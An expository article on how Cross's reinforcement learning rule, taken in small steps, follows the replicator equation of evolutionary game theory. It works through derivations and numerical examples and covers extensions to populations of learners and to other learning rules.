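# The formal equivalence between reinforcement learning rules and replicator dynamics

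## Two models: one learner's choice probabilities and a population's shares

Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (1997) that a simple rule for learning from reward, taken in very small steps, moves a learner's choice probabilities along the same path that the replicator equation gives for the shares of types in an evolving population. An action that yields more reward than the learner's current average gains probability at the same rate as a type with above-average reproductive success increases its share of the population.

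Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that improve by trial and error. They act, receive a number that measures how well the action went, and become more or less likely to act that way again. Evolutionary game theory is the study of populations in which each member's success depends on what the others do. Börgers and Sarin compared a model from each field to investigate analogies between learning and evolution. Researchers who work on groups of learning agents still start from their findings. For example, *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) credits them with uncovering a mathematical foundation common to both fields.

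### The learner

On each trial, the learner picks at random from the same n actions, choosing action i with probability pᵢ. These probabilities are never negative and sum to one. Game theorists call such a list of probabilities a mixed strategy, and a pure strategy is the special case in which one action has probability one.

After acting, the learner receives a payoff between 0 and 1 and no other information. It has no table of payoffs for its actions, and it does not find out the payoffs the other actions would have given on that trial. Its payoff may depend on what other players do, but it need not know that other players exist. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) explains that, for such a learner, other agents amount to noise in an unpredictable environment.

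Psychologists devised the first rules for such a learner, to describe how animals and people behave in the laboratory. *Markov Learning Models for Multiperson Situations, I* (Suppes and Atkinson, 1959) traces the treatment of learning as a random process to a 1950 article by William Estes. Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller followed with a paper in 1951 and a book, *Stochastic Models for Learning*, in 1955. *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning* (Bush and Mosteller, 1953) applied their theory to rats running a T-shaped maze for a reward, dogs in avoidance training, and people choosing repeatedly between two alternatives. In their theory, each event on a trial, such as finding food at the end of the left arm of the maze, applies a fixed linear transformation to the learner's choice probabilities.

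In the form that matters for the 1997 result, the new probabilities are a weighted average of the old probabilities and a list that gives probability 1 to the action just taken. *Network formation by reinforcement learning* describes the model this way and notes that it has a property Bush and Mosteller called independence of path. This means that the next probabilities depend only on the present ones, the action taken and the size of its payoff. The learner therefore keeps no record of past payoffs, and whatever it has learned is held in its choice probabilities.

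Bush and Mosteller allowed only two kinds of outcome, positive and negative (*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, 2025). The economist John Cross let the weight on the action just taken grow in proportion to the payoff. In *A Stochastic Learning Model of Economic Behavior* (1973), he modeled firms, starting with a monopoly and then moving to a simple market.

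Cross's rule runs as follows. Suppose the learner takes action i and receives the payoff r. The probability of action i then moves a fraction r of the way from its present value to one, and every other probability loses the same fraction of its present value:

pᵢ becomes pᵢ + r(1 − pᵢ)

pⱼ becomes pⱼ − r pⱼ, for every other action j

Suppose a learner has three actions, with choice probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It picks the second action and receives a payoff of 0.6. The probability of the second action rises from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.72. The other two probabilities are multiplied by 0.4, so they fall to 0.20 and 0.08. The three still sum to one, and the ratio between the two actions not taken is still five to two.

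That is a large change for one trial. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the payoff in both lines and so scales how far one trial moves the choice probabilities. With α = 0.1, the same trial would have moved them only to 0.470, 0.342 and 0.188. The rule as first written has a step size of 1, but Börgers and Sarin's result concerns the limit as the step size shrinks towards zero and the number of trials grows correspondingly. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states this result with an explicit step size and for any fixed, finite length of time.

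The restriction on payoffs keeps the probabilities between zero and one. In the example, a payoff of 1.5 with a step size of one would raise the second probability to 1.35 and push the other two below zero. Within the permitted range, any payoff above zero makes the action just taken more likely, even if that action is the worst one available, and a payoff of zero changes nothing. Better actions differ from worse ones only in how strongly their payoffs raise their probabilities when they are taken.

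Engineers arrived at the same rule while designing learning automata, devices that choose actions at random and revise the probabilities according to the responses they get. In *Learning Automata*, Narendra and Thathachar (1974) give the example of a student who picks one of several answers to a question and hears from the teacher whether it is right. The teacher is unreliable and may reject any answer, but rejects the correct one least often. In the linear reward-inaction scheme, a favourable response moves a fixed fraction of each unchosen action's probability to the chosen action, and an unfavourable response changes nothing (hence "inaction"). If a favourable response counts as a payoff of 1 and an unfavourable one as a payoff of 0, this is Cross's rule, with the fixed fraction as the step size. Narendra and Thathachar report that mathematical psychologists considered the scheme first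 and that Shapiro and Narendra later conceived it independently for engineering. Tsypkin and Poznyak called a device that uses it a "benevolent automaton" because it ignores penalties.

### The population

The population model has a large number of individuals, each belonging to one of n types. The share xᵢ of type i is the fraction of individuals that belong to it, so the shares also sum to one. The fitness fᵢ of type i is its birth rate minus its death rate, per member, and is the payoff in this model. The average fitness f̄ weights each type's fitness by its share: f̄ = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + … + xₙfₙ.

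The mathematicians Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced the equation for how the shares change in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (1978). Five years earlier, John Maynard Smith and George Price had defined the evolutionarily stable strategy, roughly a mix of types in which any small group with a different mix does worse than everyone else. Their definition identifies states in which a population might stay, but doesn't describe how it gets there. Taylor and Jonker described that process. They assumed that each individual uses a single pure strategy all its life and produces offspring that use the same one.

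Their derivation takes three lines. If there are nᵢ individuals of type i, their number grows at the rate fᵢnᵢ per unit of time. The whole population, of size N, grows at the rate f̄N. The share of type i is nᵢ/N, and the proportional growth rate of a ratio is the growth rate of the top less the growth rate of the bottom, so

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

This is the replicator equation. The left side is the rate at which the share of type i changes. The bracket on the right is the type's excess payoff, which is its own payoff minus the average. The share rises when the excess payoff is positive and falls when it is negative. The factor xᵢ appears because growth comes from existing members, so a common type's share grows faster than a rare type's with the same positive excess payoff, and a type with no members stays at zero. The equation is older than its name, which Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund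 introduced in 1983. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026), like much of the literature, cites both pairs for the dynamic.

In this example, three types have starting shares equal to the learner's starting probabilities above, and fitnesses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. The average fitness is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.36. The last column shows the shares after a tenth of a unit of time, treating the speeds as constant over that short interval.

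| Type | Share | Fitness | Excess payoff | Speed of change | Share after 0.1 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 | −0.16 | −0.080 | 0.4920 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.6 | +0.24 | +0.072 | 0.3072 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.4 | +0.04 | +0.008 | 0.2008 |

The speeds sum to zero because the shares must always sum to one. The average fitness has risen slightly, to about 0.363, so a type now needs a slightly higher fitness to grow. Type 3 is above average for now and grows, but once the spread of type 2 raises the average above 0.4, type 3 will start to shrink even though its own fitness has not changed.

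Taylor and Jonker also wrote a version with separate generations, in which the shares change once per generation and the right-hand side of the equation is also divided by 1 + f̄. Under a mild technical condition, populations near an evolutionarily stable mix always converge to it when change is continuous, but with separate generations a population can overshoot the mix and fail to settle on it.

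### When payoffs depend on other players

The fitnesses in the table were fixed numbers. In a game they depend on what others are doing, and often the others are of a different kind. In 1979 Taylor, in *Evolutionarily stable strategies with two types of player*, extended the theory to games in which each of two kinds of player has its own set of strategies; one of his cases was a model of mate desertion, with males and females as the two kinds. Each kind then has its own population and its own shares, x for the first and y for the second. Let the table A list the payoffs to the first kind, with aᵢⱼ for what type i earns against type j of the other population, and let B list the payoffs to the second kind for the same encounters. In the notation of Bloembergen and colleagues the replicator equation becomes a pair:

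dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ay)ᵢ − xᵀAy]

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ [(xᵀB)ⱼ − xᵀBy]

The term (Ay)ᵢ = aᵢ₁y₁ + aᵢ₂y₂ + … is type i's average payoff over the opponents it may meet, and xᵀAy is the average payoff in the first population. Each equation still multiplies a share by an excess payoff, but the payoffs in one population now depend on the shares in the other.

The Stag Hunt, one of the games that Bloembergen and colleagues use, is a convenient example. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Hunting stag yields a payoff of 4 if the other hunter does the same and 1 if not, while hunting hare yields 3 in either case. Suppose half of each population hunts stag. In the first population, stag hunters then average 2.5 and hare hunters 3, for an overall average of 2.75. Stag hunters are 0.25 below that average, so their share falls at a rate of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Their share would rise if more than two thirds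 of the second population hunted stag. At four fifths, for example, stag hunters would average 3.4.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can raise their own expected payoff by changing strategy alone. The Stag Hunt has three: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability two thirds. Under the replicator equation, the shares stay constant at all three, but a small disturbance can move the populations away from the third. The shares don't always end up at an equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium has both players choosing heads half the time, and the shares circle around it without converging to it.

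Two learners who follow Cross's rule can also play the Stag Hunt, with the payoffs divided by four to fit the permitted range. Each learner corresponds to an entire population, not to one organism in it. An action corresponds to a type, a choice probability to a share, and a payoff to fitness. Taylor and Jonker had already noticed that their shares can be read in two ways. Each individual might have a fixed type, or each might mix strategies, in which case a strategy's share is how often the population as a whole uses it. The mathematics is the same either way. Both readings involve many individuals, whereas Börgers and Sarin's needs only one per player.

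It is surprising that the two models agree, because they describe different processes. Cross's model has a single learner, whose choice probabilities jump depending on which action it happened to take. Taylor and Jonker's derivation has a population in which each individual plays an inherited strategy for life, and only the number of individuals playing each strategy changes. The formulas also look different. The replicator equation subtracts an average, so types that do worse than average shrink, whereas Cross's rule contains no average and raises the probability of any action that earns a positive payoff when taken. But the average appears when one calculates the expected change in the learner's probabilities. Börgers and Sarin could therefore offer their result as a "non-biological interpretation" of evolutionary game theory, whether or not one considers learning a form of selection.

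## How Cross's learning rule becomes the replicator equation

The learner's expected motion is the average change in its choice probabilities over one trial, given their current values. It follows from Cross's rule in a few lines of algebra.

### The expected change over one trial

Let uᵢ be the payoff that action i yields on average, given what any other players are currently doing. The probability pᵢ can change in two ways. The learner takes action i with probability pᵢ, and pᵢ then rises by α uᵢ (1 − pᵢ) on average. To the expected motion this contributes

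pᵢ × α uᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

The learner takes some other action j with probability pⱼ, and pᵢ then falls by α uⱼ pᵢ on average. Over all the other actions, these losses add up to

−α pᵢ × (the sum of pⱼuⱼ over every action j except i)

Both contributions contain the factor α pᵢ, so their total is

α pᵢ [uᵢ − pᵢuᵢ − (the sum of pⱼuⱼ over every action j except i)]

The two subtracted terms together make the sum of pⱼuⱼ over all the actions, which is the learner's average payoff ū. So

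expected change in pᵢ = α pᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

Apart from the step size, this is the right-hand side of the replicator equation.

The learner never calculates the average payoff ū, which enters the equation because the probabilities must sum to one, so every payoff that raises the probability of one action lowers the rest. An action that always earns something when taken can still become less likely, if the payoffs of the other actions lower its probability by more than its own payoffs raise it. On average, an action gains probability when its share of the learner's total payoff is larger than its share of the learner's choices.

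The result depends only on average payoffs, because each change is proportional to the payoff received. An action that pays 1 on a fifth of the trials and 0 on the rest has the same expected effect as one that always pays 0.2, although the individual changes it produces vary more.

The example from the previous section had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and payoffs of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. The average payoff is 0.36. With a step size of 0.1, the expected changes are

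0.1 × 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.36) = −0.0080

0.1 × 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.36) = +0.0072

0.1 × 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.36) = +0.0008

These are the changes that the population with the same shares and fitnesses went through in a tenth of a unit of time. Going through the three possible choices one at a time gives the same numbers:

| Action taken | Chance | Payoff | Change in p₁ | Change in p₂ | Change in p₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
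| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.010 | −0.006 | −0.004 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.030 | +0.042 | −0.012 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.020 | −0.012 | +0.032 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | | −0.0080 | +0.0072 | +0.0008 |

For the first action, the weighted average change is 0.5 × 0.010 − 0.3 × 0.030 − 0.2 × 0.020 = −0.008. Action 1 has the lowest payoff of the three, and it accounts for half of the learner's choices but only 28 per cent of its payoff. Its probability still rises whenever the learner chooses it, which is half the time. No single trial produces a change of −0.008, and the standard deviation of the change, about 0.018, is more than twice the size of the expected change, so a learner watched for a few trials would not look much like a population following the replicator equation.

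### Why the randomness disappears

When the step size α is small, the randomness of individual trials mostly cancels over one unit of the replicator equation's time, because that unit takes 1/α trials. Each trial is still just as random relative to its expected change, since the expected change and the possible jumps are both proportional to α.

Over 1/α trials, the expected changes add up to a total that does not shrink with α, because each is α times a number that does not depend on α. The fluctuation around the expected change on each trial has a mean of zero whatever happened before, so the variance of the summed fluctuations is the sum of their variances. No probability moves by more than α in one trial, so each variance is at most α². The total variance over 1/α trials is therefore at most (1/α) × α² = α, and the standard deviation is at most √α, which goes to zero as α does. This is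 the law of large numbers applied to one learner's successive trials.

The totals below are for the probability of action 1 in the example over one unit of time. They are approximate because the calculation holds the learner's probabilities at their starting values, which is accurate enough here.

| Step size | Trials in one unit of time | Expected change in p₁ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
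| 0.1 | 10 | −0.08 | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 100 | −0.08 | 0.018 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | −0.08 | 0.006 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | −0.08 | 0.002 |

Under the replicator equation, the first share falls from 0.5 to 0.4195 over this period. A learner with a step size of 0.1 may easily finish the ten trials more likely to take the worst action than when it started, but this is very unlikely with a step size of 0.001.

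An early fluctuation changes the learner's probabilities, and the expected motion on later trials depends on those probabilities, so an early error can grow. But the expected motion varies smoothly, so two learners with nearly equal probabilities have nearly equal expected motions. An error can therefore grow over a time T by at most a factor of the form e^(LT), where the constant L depends on the payoffs. For any fixed T, a small enough α makes the final error as small as one likes. Because the factor increases exponentially with T, the argument does not cover a learner that continues forever.

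### The theorem

Börgers and Sarin proved the result for two learners playing a game against each other. Norman (2023) restates it as a lemma in *Pigouvian Algorithmic Platform Design*. In the notation used here, the lemma is as follows.

Two players follow Cross's rule with step size α, starting from the choice probabilities p(0) and q(0). The two-population replicator equations, started from the same values, have the solution p̂(t) and q̂(t). For any finite time t, if α goes to zero while the number of trials m grows so that mα approaches t, the players' choice probabilities after m trials converge in probability to p̂(t) and q̂(t).

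On each trial the players choose independently, given their current probabilities, so action i yields the first player (Aq)ᵢ on average, exactly as in the population model. Suppose two Cross learners play the Stag Hunt, with the payoffs divided by four, and each hunts stag with probability one half. Hunting stag then yields 0.625 on average and hunting hare 0.75, so the overall average is 0.6875. The expected change in the probability of hunting stag is α × 0.5 × (0.625 − 0.6875), or −0.03125α. Apart from the factor α, this is a quarter of the rate of −0.125 for the two populations in the previous section, whose payoffs were not divided by four. Dividing every payoff by the same number slows both players equally and leaves their path unchanged. But if one player's step size were twice the other's, one of the two equations would run at double speed, and the pair could follow a different path.

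The learners and the equation start from the same point, which matters because the starting point can decide the outcome. If both Stag Hunt players begin by hunting stag with probability 0.68, the replicator equation leads to both always hunting stag, because 0.68 is just above the boundary at two thirds. With a step size of 0.1, there is about a one in ten chance that both hunt hare on the first trial. Each probability of hunting stag then falls to 0.629, and from there the replicator equation leads to both always hunting hare. With a step size of 0.001, it would take 27 such trials in a row to bring the probabilities below two thirds. A learner never tries an action that starts with zero probability, so that probability stays at zero, like the share of a type with no members. Norman assumes that every strategy starts with a positive probability.

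The condition that mα approaches t matches the number of trials to the time elapsed in the equation. If the number of trials stayed fixed as the steps shrank, the learner would hardly move. The condition that t is finite comes from the growth of errors described above. The step size needed for a given accuracy may depend on t, and for any step size, however small, the theorem does not rule out the learners eventually diverging from the equation's solution. Their behavior over unlimited time requires a separate analysis, which gives a different result.

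Convergence in probability means that, for any margin of error, the chance that the learners finish outside it goes to zero as the step size does. When the step size is small but not zero, an occasional run may still end far from the replicator solution.

Norman applies the lemma to two firms whose algorithms learn which pricing rule to use. Each trial in this model is an entire repeated pricing game, so it would be odd to imagine many trials happening in an instant. He suggests reading the limit as the amount of training the algorithms need before the replicator equation describes them well. This is probably the most practical reading, since a learner that takes small steps needs more trials.

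In *Mutation-bias learning*, Bauer, West and colleagues (2026) proved a similar theorem for a rule that adds a small constant pull towards a fixed mix of actions. Without the pull, it is Cross's rule. Their theorem allows any number of players, and for a given time and margin of error, one step size is small enough for every starting point. They also point out that payoffs need not lie between 0 and 1, provided they are bounded and never negative and the step size is small enough to keep the probabilities in range. Adding a constant to all payoffs can make negative ones positive, and the constant cancels out of uᵢ − ū.

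Later papers do not always repeat the conditions. For example, *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) states in a lemma that the trajectory of Cross learning converges to that of the replicator equation as α goes to zero, but does not mention a time limit or specify the kind of convergence. Read literally, this lemma is stronger than the result Börgers and Sarin proved.

### Small steps and large populations

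The theorem has two learners throughout, and only the step size changes. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* therefore distinguishes this limit from the one in which the number of agents goes to infinity. Biologists usually derive the replicator equation from the second limit, as the behaviour of a finite population that grows very large.

The standard model of a finite population is the Moran process. The population has a fixed number N of individuals. At each step one individual reproduces, with a chance proportional to its payoff, and its offspring replaces another individual picked at random. *Cancer treatment scheduling and dynamic heterogeneity in social dilemmas of tumour acidity* (2016) uses a derivation by Arne Traulsen, Jens Christian Claussen and Christoph Hauert in which the random fluctuations are proportional to 1/√N, and so vanish when the population is large. In this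 respect the step size of a learner corresponds to one over the size of a population:

| | Cross learner | Moran population |
|---|---|---|
| One event | One trial | One birth and one death |
| Largest change from one event | α | 1/N |
| Events in a unit of time | About 1/α | About N |
| Typical fluctuation over that time | About √α | About 1/√N |

The limits are not quite identical. In the Moran process the excess payoff appears divided by the average payoff:

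dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄) / f̄

The division comes from how individuals reproduce. Every step of the Moran process includes exactly one birth, however badly the population is doing, so only relative payoffs matter. A Cross learner, by contrast, barely changes after a low payoff and does not change at all after a payoff of zero. As *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) explains, a Moran population evolves quickly when its average payoff is low and slowly when it is high. If selection is weak, meaning that payoffs only slightly affect the chance of reproducing, the average is nearly constant and the process follows the ordinary replicator equation, up to a change in speed. *Replicator dynamics as the large population limit of a discrete Moran process* (2025) derives the equation under weak selection from pairwise encounters between individuals.

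Weaker selection takes longer to change the shares, so random changes have more time to accumulate. If w is the strength of selection, it takes about N/w births for selection to change the shares substantially. Each birth adds a variance of about 1/N², so the total variance is about 1/(Nw). The population follows the replicator equation only if N grows faster than 1/w. If the two grow at the same rate, random changes in the shares, which geneticists call genetic drift, remain even as the population grows without bound. *Scaling limits for Moran processes on metric strategy spaces* (2026) proves that both outcomes occur, depending on how population size, strength of selection and the length of a time step vary together. This problem does not arise for Cross's rule over a fixed time, because α multiplies both the expected change and the fluctuation.

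When genetic drift persists in the large-population limit, that limit is the Kimura equation, which tracks the probabilities of all the possible shares. *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025) notes that for short times these probabilities are concentrated around a single state, which changes as the replicator equation predicts. In biology too, then, the match with the replicator equation is restricted to limited times.

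Imitation can also lead to the replicator equation. In *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024), each individual compares its payoff with someone else's and may switch to that person's strategy. A large population follows the replicator equation if the chance of switching is proportional to the difference in payoffs, but follows a different equation if the chance is a nonlinear function of that difference, as in the widely used Fermi rule. The link between Cross's rule and the replicator equation likewise depends on probabilities moving in proportion to the payoff. If they moved by the square of the payoff, the learner would favour actions with variable payoffs over steady ones with the same average.

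In the working-paper version of their article, Börgers and Sarin compared the continuous-time limits of a biological model and the learning model. Another biological model matches the learning model even more closely. Its population is infinite, with one type for each of the learner's actions, and each type's share equals the probability of choosing that action. One individual is picked at random, and its offspring replace a fraction αr of the whole population, where r is its payoff. The new shares are exactly the probabilities that Cross's rule gives after one trial. Even though the population is infinite, its shares jump randomly, because one parent's offspring can replace a noticeable fraction of it. The jumps become negligible only as α becomes small.

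### Populations of learners

The replicator equation does not generally describe a large population of Cross learners. Hopkins (1995) reports in *Learning, Matching and Aggregation* that Börgers and Sarin pointed this out. In their theorem, a single learner corresponds to a whole population, so a population of learners is something like a population of populations. Describing it requires knowing how the choice probabilities vary from learner to learner, which cannot be read from a single list of shares.

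Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, worked out the case of two actions. Let p be a learner's probability of taking the first action. In the small-step limit, it changes at the rate

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(u₁ − u₂)

which is the replicator equation for two actions. Let ρ(p) be the density of learners at each value of p. Learners move along the line from 0 to 1 at the speeds just given, and the density at any point changes according to how many arrive and how many leave:

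∂ρ/∂t = −∂/∂p [ρ p(1 − p)(u₁ − u₂)]

The population's mean probability m then changes at a rate equal to the payoff gap u₁ − u₂ times the average of p(1 − p) over all the learners. Under the replicator equation the gap would be multiplied by m(1 − m). The two differ by exactly the variance of p among the learners:

average of p(1 − p) = m(1 − m) − variance of p

If all the learners have the same probability, the variance is zero and the mean follows the replicator equation. If half have a probability of 0.2 and half 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the variance 0.09, so the mean moves at 64 per cent of the replicator speed. If half always take one action and half always take the other, the mean does not move, whatever the payoffs. Hu and colleagues found that any population in which each learner has settled on one action is in a steady state. The replicator equation does work for a population of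 animals that each play one strategy for life, because the better players leave more offspring. Learners have no offspring, and one that has become certain of the worse action cannot switch to the better one.

Hu and colleagues compared their equation with simulations of 1,000 agents, averaged over 100 runs. The agents played games such as contributing to a public good, choosing between Mac and Windows, and deciding whether to go to a bar that might be crowded. The equation predicted the average behaviour well for Cross learners and for two other kinds of learner. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) uses the same kind of equation for learners that keep an estimate of each action's payoff, again ignoring random fluctuations in the individual learner.

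When Cross learners may start with different mixed strategies, Lahkar and Seymour (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, call the corresponding equation the replicator continuity equation. It reduces to the ordinary replicator equation when all the learners start with the same mixed strategy. Their strategies then remain identical because, in the small-step limit, they follow the same expected motion without random variation.

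With steps of ordinary size, the learners' probabilities diverge. In the three-action example, all the learners start with a probability of 0.5 for action 1, and after one trial some have 0.51, some 0.48 and some 0.47. In a very large population, the average over these learners is almost exactly the expected value. But because the learners now differ, the mean no longer follows the replicator equation. Adding more learners makes the mean more predictable but doesn't make the learners more alike, which requires smaller steps.

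With two actions, differences among learners affect how fast the mean moves but not its direction. Hopkins proved this for a wide class of learning and evolutionary processes in two-action games. With three actions, the direction can change as well. In an example with the same payoffs of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, half the learners choose the three actions with probabilities of 0.1, 0.54 and 0.36, and the other half with probabilities of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04. The mean probabilities are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

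| Action | Payoff | Mean probability | Speed if all learners are alike | Speed with the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.080 | −0.029 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.072 | +0.041 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.008 | −0.012 |

Action 3 yields more than the population's average payoff of 0.36, so it would spread under the replicator equation, but among these learners it declines. Most of the probability of taking action 3 belongs to the first group, whose members take action 2 even more often and average 0.488, which is more than action 3 yields. Each learner's probabilities change according to how an action's payoff compares with that learner's own average, not the population's.

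Such differences can decide which outcome a population reaches. Lahkar and Seymour studied coordination games with three actions, in which players do best by all choosing the same one. The action the population settled on depended on the variance of the learners' initial strategies. Applying the replicator equation to the mean strategy alone could therefore predict the wrong equilibrium.

Hopkins compares learning with another kind of evolution, in which individuals inherit mixed strategies and pass them on unchanged. In his example, players meet at random and earn 0.5 if they choose different actions and nothing if they choose the same one. On average they take the first action with probability two thirds, so the second action pays better. In the evolving population, individuals who take the first action less often than average leave more offspring and the rest leave fewer. (The 1995 text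 gives the dividing line as one third, but with these payoffs it is two thirds.) In the learning population, nobody is replaced, and every learner becomes less likely to take the first action. In both populations, the mean probability of the first action moves towards the equilibrium of one half, but at different speeds.

Learners who start with different probabilities still differ when the population mean settles at one half. Under the equation for two actions, all learners' odds, p/(1 − p), change by the same factor over any period. Suppose half the learners start at p = 0.8 and half at p = 0.6. When the mean reaches one half, the two groups are at about 0.62 and 0.38. Both actions then yield the same payoff, so the probabilities stop changing. Lahkar and Seymour give an example of a two-action game in which such differences persist while the mean converges to a mixed equilibrium.

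The replicator equation is still a fair guide to whether the mean of such a population returns to a mix of strategies after a small disturbance. Hopkins proved that it does if the mix is evolutionarily stable and includes every strategy that does equally well against it. This holds for reinforcement learners, the replicator equation and several other processes, even though they take different paths. He also cites laboratory experiments by Daniel Friedman, in which people were matched anonymously and at random. Their average behaviour converged to a stable mix of this kind, while most individuals kept to a single action.

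## How the treatment of payoffs decides what a rule learns to choose

Cross's rule is one of many whose expected motion resembles the replicator equation. In *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules*, Börgers, Morales and Sarin (2004) looked for rules that improve a learner's choices when the learner knows almost nothing about the payoffs in advance. They found a large variety, all linked to the replicator equation.

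They considered two kinds of improvement in an environment, which they define as a list of payoff distributions, one for each action. A rule is absolutely expedient if the learner's expected payoff rises from one trial to the next. It is monotone if the total probability of the actions with the highest average payoff rises in expectation. Each condition must hold in every environment except those where all actions have the same average payoff.

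The first condition comes from engineering. Narendra and Thathachar call a learning automaton expedient if it eventually does better than random choice, and absolutely expedient if its expected penalty falls at every step, whatever the penalty probabilities are.

Cross's rule meets both conditions. In the three-action example of the previous section, the best action gains probability on average and the expected payoff rises.

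### Why the response must be a straight line

A rule with either property must change each probability by an affine function of the payoff, that is, a constant plus a multiple of the payoff.

Börgers and colleagues call a rule unbiased if the expected change in each action's probability is zero whenever all actions have the same average payoff. A monotone or absolutely expedient rule must be unbiased. To see why, suppose all actions have the same average payoff but one loses probability in expectation. If that action's average payoff rises slightly, it becomes the best action, but it still loses probability in expectation when the increase is small enough. The rule is therefore not monotone. It is also not absolutely expedient, because probability moves from the best action to worse ones.

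Next, suppose that every action yields a payoff of 0.5 for certain. Under an unbiased rule, the choice probabilities don't change on average. If one action's payoff is instead decided by a coin toss between 0.2 and 0.8, every action still has an average payoff of 0.5, so the probabilities must again stay the same on average. This requires the rule's responses to 0.2 and 0.8 to average to its response to 0.5. The same must hold for every other gamble, so the response must be a straight-line function of the payoff.

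Oyarzun and Sarin (2011), in *Learning and Risk Aversion*, restate the resulting formula. After the learner takes action j and receives the payoff r, the probability of every other action i changes as follows:

pᵢ becomes pᵢ − pᵢ(aⱼᵢ + bⱼᵢ r)

Action j takes up whatever the others lose. The constants aⱼᵢ and slopes bⱼᵢ may differ from one pair of actions to another and may depend on the current probabilities. Under Cross's rule all the constants are zero and all the slopes equal the step size α. Other choices have to satisfy a balancing condition, which ensures that nothing moves on average when all actions pay the same. Given that condition, the constants cancel from the expected motion:

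expected change in pᵢ = pᵢ × (the sum of pⱼ bⱼᵢ (uᵢ − uⱼ) over every other action j)

If all the slopes equal α, this reduces to α pᵢ(uᵢ − ū), the replicator equation. Otherwise it is a weighted replicator equation, in which some comparisons between actions count more than others.

A slope can even be negative. Suppose a commuter chooses among three routes, and the first two share a bridge. A good trip on route 1 might make the commuter slightly more likely to try route 2 as well, at the expense of route 3. Let the slope between routes 1 and 2 be −0.1α, let the other slopes be α, and let the three routes be equally likely at present, with these average payoffs:

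| Route | Average payoff | Expected change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.003α |
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.039α |
| 3 | 0.59 | +0.042α |

The expected payoff rises by about 0.015α, but the best route loses probability. Part of its growth depends on good trips along route 2, and route 2 is bad. The rule is therefore not monotone. It does raise the expected payoff from this starting point in every environment where the routes differ. Oyarzun (2014) showed that the expected change in expected payoff is always a quadratic form in the actions' relative payoffs, and used this to characterize the absolutely expedient rules completely. When the slope is the same in both directions between any two actions, the quadratic form is the sum, over all pairs of actions, of

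pᵢ pⱼ bᵢⱼ (uᵢ − uⱼ)²

A slightly negative slope for one pair does no harm as long as the other pairs outweigh it. Monotonicity, however, doesn't allow any pair to have a negative slope, because in some environment that pair would account for nearly all of the best action's advantage.

With only two actions there is one pair and one slope b, so the first action's probability changes by b p₁p₂(u₁ − u₂) on average. Absolutely expedient rules then differ only in how fast they move toward the better action, and Börgers and colleagues proved that one of them dominates all the others. By the formula, it must be the rule with the steepest slope that keeps both probabilities between zero and one. For payoffs from 0 to 1, that slope is one divided by the larger probability. It is 1.25 when the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, compared with at most 1 under Cross's rule. When the probabilities are equal,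 it is 2, so a payoff of 1 makes the action just taken certain and a payoff of 0 makes the other action certain.

A learner that started with equal probabilities and used this rule could therefore commit to the worse action after one lucky trial. The rule dominates only in that it gives the largest expected improvement on the next trial. Oyarzun and Ruf (2012) point out in *Convergence in Models with Bounded Expected Relative Hazard Rates* that the 2004 conditions concern the change from one period to the next and leave the long run open. They proved that rules of this kind reach the best action with high probability if the steps are small enough.

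Linearity also matters for imitation. Oyarzun and Ruf describe conditions that Karl Schlag found in 1998 for imitation to raise a population's expected average payoff in every period. The chance of switching from one action to another, minus the chance of the opposite switch, has to increase linearly with the difference in their payoffs.

### Curved responses and attitudes to risk

Under an unbiased rule, only average payoffs affect the expected motion, so the learner is neutral towards risk. Oyarzun and Sarin studied rules whose response to payoffs is curved. They measured payoffs in money because economists define risk aversion by how people choose between gambles for money.

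One action is safer than another with the same average payoff if every risk-averse person who knew the odds would prefer it. Economists say it second-order stochastically dominates the other. Oyarzun and Sarin call a learning rule monotonically risk averse if the total probability of choosing the safest actions never falls in expectation, in any environment.

Such a rule must be impartial, meaning that no probability moves on average when all the actions have exactly the same distribution of payoffs. This is a weaker condition than being unbiased. An impartial rule can shift probability on average between a sure 0.5 and a coin toss between 0 and 1 because their distributions differ, while an unbiased rule cannot because their mean payoffs are equal. Impartiality can be tested by supposing that every action gives a payoff of r for certain. For every value of r, the learner's expected probabilities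 after the trial must equal its probabilities before it.

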